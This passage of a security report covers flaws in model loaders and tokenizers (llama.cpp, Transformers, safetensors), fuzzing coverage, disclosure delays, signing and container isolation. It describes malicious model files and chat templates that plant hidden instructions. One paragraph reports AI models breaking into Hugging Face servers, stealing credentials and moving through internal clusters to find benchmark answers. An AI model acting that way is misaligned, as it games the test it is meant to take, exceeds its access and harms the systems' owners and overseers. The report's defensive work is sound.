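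Random changes rarely produce a file that triggers the error with the scores. With eight tokens, the scores take up 32 bytes. If the fuzzer changes only the declared type, the reader takes the first eight bytes as scores, treats the remaining 24 as the next metadata entry and probably rejects the file. To trigger the error, the fuzzer also has to remove those 24 bytes. A structure-aware fuzzer can do this because it uses the format's rules to keep the rest of the file consistent.

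Fuzzers work best with small inputs. They would almost certainly miss CVE-2025-49847, which requires a token of more than two gigabytes, because files that large would make every attempt very slow.

### Which tokenizers get continuous fuzzing

OSS-Fuzz has tested llama.cpp since at least September 2024. GCVE's *osv-2024-1090* (2024) records an invalid read, found by OSS-Fuzz, that occurred while the loading function was freeing a model. It also lists a range of changes that contains the fix.

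Regular fuzzing doesn't guarantee that the important code runs. Fuzz Introspector, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), compares the functions that each fuzz target could reach with those it actually ran. Fuzz Introspector (2026) lists six targets for llama.cpp in a report from 12 April:

| Fuzz target | What it tests | Functions within reach | Functions it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
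| `fuzz_load_model` | Loading a model | 1,103 | 56 |
| `fuzz_structured` | Loading a model | 1,103 | 56 |
| `fuzz_inference` | Loading and running a model | 1,521 | 232 |
| `fuzz_grammar` | Rules for the output format | 285 | 19 |
| `fuzz_json_to_grammar` | Converting JSON into such rules | 675 | 511 |
| `fuzz_apply_template` | Built-in chat formats | 17 | 7 |

The two fuzz targets for loading a model didn't run any code in `gguf.cpp`, the GGUF reader. They probably stop while the loader is choosing a processor for the model, since most of the code they never run comes after that step. `fuzz_structured` isn't new, as it already appears in a November report from Fuzz Introspector (2025).

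Only `fuzz_inference` ran any of the GGUF reader. Despite its name, it ran none of the code in `llama-context.cpp`, which llama.cpp needs for inference. None of the six is dedicated to testing tokenization, and the report lists no files from the Jinja interpreter. Outside these six, *Specialized Harnesses*, a manual by GitHub user professor-moody, lists a target for llama-server's request handling that includes a tokenizing function.

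The long history of fuzzing is therefore weak evidence that llama.cpp's tokenizer and GGUF reader are safe. Better fuzz targets would probably help more than additional computing time.

SentencePiece also has an OSS-Fuzz project. Android's copy of SentencePiece contains a single fuzz target (Google, 2020), which varies the text and the settings for random sampling. The target never loads a model, so it can't test the parser for `.model` files, and the tokenizer should return an error almost immediately. OSS-Fuzz later found an out-of-bounds read in the function that splits text, which this target couldn't have reached, so someone has probably added a better target since.

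There appears to be no public evidence that anyone continuously fuzzes Hugging Face's tokenizers library. The library would suit fuzzing well because a fuzzer can detect panics, such as the one in CVE-2026-85670, without a sanitizer. Testers would still need a sanitizer for Oniguruma, the C regular expression engine that the library uses.

Writing a good fuzz target takes work. Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* tells developers to make sure the fuzzer "can make at least some progress". CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes targets that run without discovering new code, and others that fail at the first check because nobody set up the data a function needs. CERT Polska's experimental system, fuzzlab, detects such problems and has a language model rewrite the faulty target. It has found vulnerabilities in the web firewall ModSecurity and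 in Oracle's VirtualBox. Such a system should detect that llama.cpp's two loading targets stop early, but CERT Polska doesn't mention testing model loaders.

### Varying the timing of requests

Some defects appear only when several valid requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for serving engines that looks for these defects by varying a schedule of requests instead of a file. GRIEF can shift a request by a few milliseconds, cancel it, disconnect the client or combine parts of two schedules.

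GRIEF checks for crashes, long delays and changed answers. An engine's answers can change for harmless reasons, so GRIEF repeats a suspicious schedule with random sampling turned off and finds the first token that differs. If the original token was almost as likely as the new one, GRIEF discards the case.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a small Qwen model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and two received CVE numbers. Their breakdown adds up to only 13:

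| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data shared between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe delays for other users | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One of the corruption defects, CVE-2026-7141, affected the cache where an engine keeps intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations. In one test, a model was asked to add 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. It answered 87 when it ran alone, but 63 in all 10 trials alongside the attacker's request, because it left out the 24. The attacker couldn't control what the wrong answer would be, and three unrelated attack prompts produced the same corrupted text.

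Another test measured how long eight clients waited for the first token of an answer. The median wait was 12.1 milliseconds before the attack. During 47 minutes of attack requests from a single client, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error and recovered when the attack stopped.

GRIEF doesn't test file parsers because it sends only valid requests to a server that has already loaded its model. The model package stays the same, so no schedule of requests can produce a bad length or a missing token in its files. The tokenizer runs on every request, but GRIEF's artificial prompts are designed to control how much text the requests share, not to contain strange characters.

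GRIEF's approach would suit the race in llama-server that can free the vocabulary during a request. It can already insert waiting periods into a schedule. A tester would have to add support for llama.cpp, turn on the sleep option and include requests large enough to keep a worker thread busy.

### Harm without a malfunction

A fuzzer needs a sign of failure, such as a crash, a delay or a sanitizer report. Neither a tokenizer with two swapped token IDs nor a chat template that adds a hidden instruction produces one. A scanner also can't detect the swap unless it has a trusted copy of the file or tests the model.

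Testers can choose other signs of failure. For example, they could load altered configurations with `trust_remote_code` set to False and treat any download of code as a failure. This might have exposed CVE-2026-4372, but the fuzzer would have needed a list of the library's internal settings because it would almost never generate the 29-character key by chance.

A harmless value can also become dangerous when the loader changes. ConfigScan appeared in May 2025, three months before the first version of Transformers that Pluto Security lists as vulnerable to CVE-2026-4372. A scanner could have correctly approved a file with the internal attention key in May, but the same file would have been unsafe to load with the August version.

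Hugging Face scans a repository whenever someone uploads a change, according to Siddiq and colleagues. That schedule doesn't cover an old file that a new loader makes dangerous. To cover such files, the site would have to rescan its existing packages after each relevant release, with rules for the newly dangerous settings. Someone would have to discover those settings first, and Transformers had been vulnerable for almost six months when Pluto Security reported one of them.

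## Disclosure, repair and containment

Once someone has found a defect, the maintainers have to accept the report and write a fix, and anyone whose product contains the code has to adopt the fix. All of these steps have gone wrong in practice.

### Cyera's reports to llama.cpp

Tokarev and Itach began reporting defects to llama.cpp through GitHub's private advisories in July 2025. Their timeline includes these reports:

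| Subject | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in the core library | 13 July 2025 | Closed without a fix on 5 January 2026 |
| Flaws in the sample code for Android | 7 January 2026 | Closed the same day |
| Use-after-free in llama-server | About April 2026 | Closed without a fix about a month later |

The maintainers had a good reason to close the Android reports, because they had replaced the sample's native code three weeks earlier. Tokarev and Itach still count one of those flaws as only partly fixed, since the new C++ code has no locks of its own. The timeline lists no reason for the other two closures, and the first of them took 176 days.

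The researchers also requested CVE numbers from MITRE, which runs the CVE programme. MITRE issued request numbers in October and November 2025 but never assigned CVEs, despite months of reminders. VulnCheck reserved ten CVE numbers on 7 May 2026.

On 1 June, five of the ten findings were still unpatched: an integer overflow, an out-of-bounds read, a heap overflow and the two use-after-free flaws in llama-server. Of these, only the use-after-free flaws involve the tokenizer. Judging by Debian's build numbers, four of the other five findings were in the old Android sample and went away when the sample was removed. The maintainers therefore seem to have fixed only one of the ten in place. Cyera published its findings on 7 August, almost 13 months after the first report, with its own patches for the five that remained.

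The project had once patched flaws much faster. Willison, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, describes GGUF flaws that the developers learned of on 23 January 2024 and had patched by 29 January.

### Which reports the maintainers accept

llama.cpp's policy, as Debian packaged it in March 2026, describes the maintainers as volunteers working "on a reasonable-effort basis" and asks for at least 90 days to prepare a fix. Reporters must supply a working demonstration, and the maintainers reject reports written entirely by AI. An earlier version, llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md*, allowed AI-assisted reports if the reporter disclosed the AI's role and reviewed the result.

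The March policy covers the core library, both GGUF readers and most of llama-server, but excludes server bugs that can cause denial of service. An earlier change, *security* (ngxson, 2026), which the project accepted on 11 January, had narrowed the definition of a vulnerability. ngxson argued that day that the security programme should cover the server only when it is used on public networks.

Under these rules, the maintainers could have classed the sleep-mode flaws as denial of service, because Tokarev and Itach demonstrated a crash and a controlled read but no takeover. That might justify a lower priority, but a use-after-free is a memory error and should still be fixed.

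The policy is harder to apply to malicious model files. It covers the GGUF readers but excludes every topic in its advice on safe use, including untrusted models. That advice tells users to run such models only in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. It also tells them not to run llama-server on an untrusted network, although ngxson wanted the security programme to focus on public networks. The project still fixed the GGUF overflow CVE-2026-27940, in a build newer than the one that contained this policy.

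By July 2026, llama.cpp had apparently stopped accepting private reports. *llama.cpp / GGML*, a bug report by an unnamed researcher, quotes the project's instructions as "Emails will be ignored", followed by a request to submit patches as public pull requests. *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) also mentions filing a public issue, as the project had instructed. This is weaker evidence of a change, because the March policy already sent web interface bugs to the public issue tracker.

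A public report can tell attackers about a defect before a fix exists, but it at least lets users turn off the affected feature. A private report does little for users if nobody acts on it for months. Projects with enough people can do better. Under vLLM's security policy, a team examines reports privately, fixes severe flaws before disclosing them and notifies a group in advance.

On 30 November 2026, Debian's tracking page for its *llama.cpp* package listed 16 open security issues in the newest version. In seven of these, the project had not accepted a proposed fix, had not responded, or had let the report close automatically after inactivity. The list doesn't prove that all 16 flaws remain, because in October Debian marked eight of them, including all five from Cyera, as "undetermined".

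Hugging Face fixed the kernel flaw in Transformers within ten days of Pluto Security's report, though the CVE record took another 81 days. Its handling of a deserialization flaw in December 2025 was less reassuring. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers GLM4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an outside bounty programme rejected the report as out of scope one day after receiving it. Hugging Face then closed the case as a duplicate, which, if correct, means it already knew about the flaw. Zero Day Initiative published the flaw nine days after submitting it, before users had a patch.

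### Copies in other products

Users of Ollama, LM Studio, Jan or GPT4All get a llama.cpp fix only after that product's developers update their copy of llama.cpp and the user installs the new version. Dozens of projects also copied the old Android sample, according to Tokarev and Itach. Replacing the sample in llama.cpp did not change those copies.

Even tracing a fix can be difficult. The GGUF reader is part of ggml, a library that exists both as a separate project and as a copy inside llama.cpp. When the record for CVE-2025-53630 appeared, Christian (2025), in *Bug#1109124*, noticed that the fix had reached the copy in llama.cpp but not the separate ggml. Debian packages the two separately, so updating llama.cpp alone would not have repaired the library. The new llama.cpp also wouldn't build with the old ggml, because the interface between them had changed. The delay was short, since Debian's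 record of the flaw lists a ggml snapshot from 11 July 2025 as the first fixed version, but it could have lasted much longer if the package's maintainer hadn't looked.

Distributing a fix adds further delay. On 30 November 2026, Debian's testing branch still had two llama.cpp flaws that its newer, unstable branch no longer had. In one of them, CVE-2026-133710, the loader multiplies numbers from a GGUF file, the result wraps round, and the loader then writes past the end of its list of layers. llama.cpp had fixed this in build b12556, but the newer Debian package hadn't moved to testing because it lacked a build for one type of processor and hadn't completed its waiting period.

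When a package may contain a flaw, Red Hat opens a ticket and asks the package's maintainer to check. The maintainer may not be able to tell from the version number, because developers can patch an old copy or remove the vulnerable feature.

### No known attacks through these defects

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using one of these parser defects against real users. In June 2026, Radical Notion's *ggml-org llama.cpp Vulnerabilities*, a page that compiles CVE data, listed 13 records for llama.cpp. All 13 had public exploit code, but none was in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The catalogue is useful for tracking widespread attacks, but it could easily miss the theft of a few passwords from a researcher's laptop.

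Attackers have had easier methods than exploiting parser defects. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes goober2, a model on the Hub that used pickle to try to give a remote computer control of the victim's machine. It may have been a researcher's test, since it apparently came from a South Korean research network. The malicious GGUF packages that Düzgün found in November 2026 come closest to a parser attack, but their altered chat templates don't need a parser defect to do harm.

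The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face started with a malicious dataset, not a model's tokenizer or configuration. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the dataset ran code on a processing server in two ways, through a dataset loader that accepted remote code and through a template injection in the dataset's configuration. The intruder, which Fortune (2026) identifies as OpenAI models looking for answers to a benchmark, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

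These two routes closely resemble the failures of `trust_remote_code` and the unsandboxed chat templates, so the incident is evidence that such designs are exploitable. The harm also depends heavily on what the compromised process can reach. In this incident, the first server mattered mainly because it led to credentials for other systems.

### Hashes and signatures

The Hub keeps each version of a repository under an identifier called a revision. If a team pins a revision, it keeps getting the same files even after the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, uploads new ones. The team can also record a hash of every file to detect changes to its local copy. A hash is a short value calculated from the file's contents, and practically any edit changes it.

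Pinning would stop a later upload from swapping "deny" and "allow". It doesn't help if the first version was already malicious, or if the configuration makes the loader fetch code from a second, unpinned repository. The list of hashes also has to cover the whole folder, not just the weights. If the check ignores files that aren't on the list, an attacker can add a new chat template.

llama.cpp's policy advises comparing a download's hash with "a known-good value", but users first need a trustworthy source for that value. A hash on the same page as the file proves little, because an attacker who can replace the file there can often replace the hash too.

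A digital signature lets users detect tampering with a model package. With the tools from OpenSSF's model-signing project, a publisher hashes each file in the package and signs a list of the hashes. A user then checks the signature against the publisher's key or verified identity, and the files against the list. If someone who runs a mirror or breaks into a download folder edits the tokenizer, it will no longer match its hash in the signed list.

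Anyone can sign a package, including an attacker, so users have to decide whose signatures to accept. When a volunteer converts a publisher's safetensors package into a GGUF file, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file because its bytes are different. The volunteer can sign it, but users then have to trust the volunteer. Neither signatures nor hashes prevent a prompt from crashing an unmodified tokenizer.

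### Stricter readers

An allowlist of configuration keys would have stopped the kernel attack in CVE-2026-4372, but perhaps not the LightGlue flaw, because a list built from each class's declared settings would have included LightGlue's own `trust_remote_code`. The loader must also block settings that a file should never control. A check on configuration keys would not detect edited vocabularies.

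Size limits protect against oversized tokens, two-gigabyte prompts and regular expressions with quadratic running time. Depth limits prevent nested data from exhausting the stack. Neither helps with a regular expression that takes exponential time on 40 characters, or with a GGUF file whose vocabulary is one token too short.

Rewriting a parser in Rust turns most out-of-bounds accesses into panics, but it doesn't prevent a configuration file from naming a dangerous function. The new parser can also tokenize some text differently from the old one.

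The safetensors format combines several of these measures. A file contains the length of its header, then a JSON header with each tensor's name, type, shape and position, and then the tensor values. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI paid the security company Trail of Bits to examine the Rust library in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports ten findings, none of high severity, from two person-weeks of work.

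One of them was the same mistake as in llama.cpp's GGUF reader. The library multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow. On the imaginary 8-bit computer, a tensor of 20 by 13 one-byte numbers needs 260 bytes, but the computed size wraps to 4. If the header allotted four bytes to the tensor, the library accepted the file. When a program later tried to read a number beyond those four bytes, Rust's bounds check caused a panic.

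The library also didn't check for extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could create a file that was valid in two formats, so that one program loaded a safetensors model and another loaded a different Keras model. The auditors demonstrated the idea with their own report, which was both a PDF and a ZIP archive. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the developers fixed this gap. The loader can now reject a file with a program appended to its weights, a technique that one of the malicious GGUF campaigns used.

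Different parsers can still interpret the same JSON differently. If a header contains the same key twice, the Rust library rejects it, Python's standard parser keeps the last value, and a popular Go parser keeps the first. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended a precise specification that forbids duplicate keys, and eventually a binary header in place of JSON.

EleutherAI's summary of the audit reports no critical flaw that led to code execution. This is fair for the library, but the audit also found that the script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors loaded them with unrestricted pickle. HiddenLayer later found the same unsafe loading in the Hub's conversion service. Users could avoid pickle by downloading only safetensors files, but the service still loaded pickle files to create them.

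The library limits the header to 100 megabytes, which leaves room for a million entries of 100 bytes each. *Vulnerability Report* warns that a header with more than 100,000 entries could exhaust a server. That seems exaggerated for 100,000 entries, which would take up ten megabytes at that size, because a modern JSON parser can usually read that much in well under a second. A separate limit on the number of tensors would still be sensible.

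Most importantly, safetensors protects only the weights, so the tokenizer, configuration and chat template in the same package need their own checks.

### Isolation

Isolation helps even against undiscovered defects, because it limits what an attacker gains from a successful exploit. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* recommends loading models in containers that have no host credentials, no outbound network access and minimal file access. A container is a group of processes with its own restricted view of the computer.

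In a container without network access, the loader can't download a kernel from an unknown publisher, and malicious code inside the package can't send stolen data to its author. Keeping credentials out of the container leaves that code little to steal. Isolation also protects users when safety settings fail, as with the three Diffusers flaws described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. It doesn't correct a tampered vocabulary or a misleading answer, because the program's normal output still has to leave the container.

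Containment also depends on whose data shares a process. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw that lets someone who can upload models read memory from an Ollama server. Removing passwords from the machine would not protect other users' prompts in that memory. Each user's prompts need a separate process, and preferably a separate container.

### Testing public models on a shared server

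Suppose six researchers test new public models on a shared server. They load the packages while logged in to their own accounts, which contain their SSH keys, cloud passwords and unpublished results. One malicious package could expose all of this to its author.

They could divide the work into three stages:

1. An account with network access but no valuable credentials downloads a pinned revision. A script refuses pickle and Python files, rejects unexpected configuration keys, compares the tokenizer and template with the original publisher's versions, and records a hash of every file.
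2. A new container checks the hashes and loads the package from a read-only folder. It has one graphics processor to itself, no network, no access to the researchers' files, and limits on memory and time.
3. A program outside the container sends in the test questions and scores the answers. The correct answers stay outside.

The results would depend on the attack:

| Attack | Loading from a personal account | The three stages |
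|---|---|---|
| GGUF file that achieves code execution | Attacker can steal keys and data | Attacker controls a container with little to steal |
| `config.json` that names a malicious kernel | A vulnerable loader runs it | The script rejects the key, and the container couldn't download the kernel anyway |
| Swapped words in a derived model's tokenizer | Test results are misleading | The comparison reveals the change |
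| Hidden instruction in an original publisher's template | Researchers may not notice | Researchers may not notice |
| Prompt that keeps the tokenizer busy for hours | The job hangs | The time limit ends the job |

Containers share the host's operating system kernel, so an attacker who also has an exploit for that kernel or for the graphics driver could escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it a stronger barrier and a better choice for models that need their own Python code. According to llama.cpp's policy, processes on the same graphics processor may leak data to each other, so each container gets its own graphics processor.

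The team should pin the model packages but keep updating the loader. A container image that nobody has rebuilt for a year gives reproducible results, but it also still contains the parser defects that became known during that year.

Tests of agents are harder to isolate because an agent may need to browse the web or call other services. The team can provide simulated websites inside the container, or route requests through a proxy that permits only the addresses the test needs. Malicious code could still send data out through any permitted service that accepts uploads, so the container still shouldn't hold anything that would cause serious harm if stolen.
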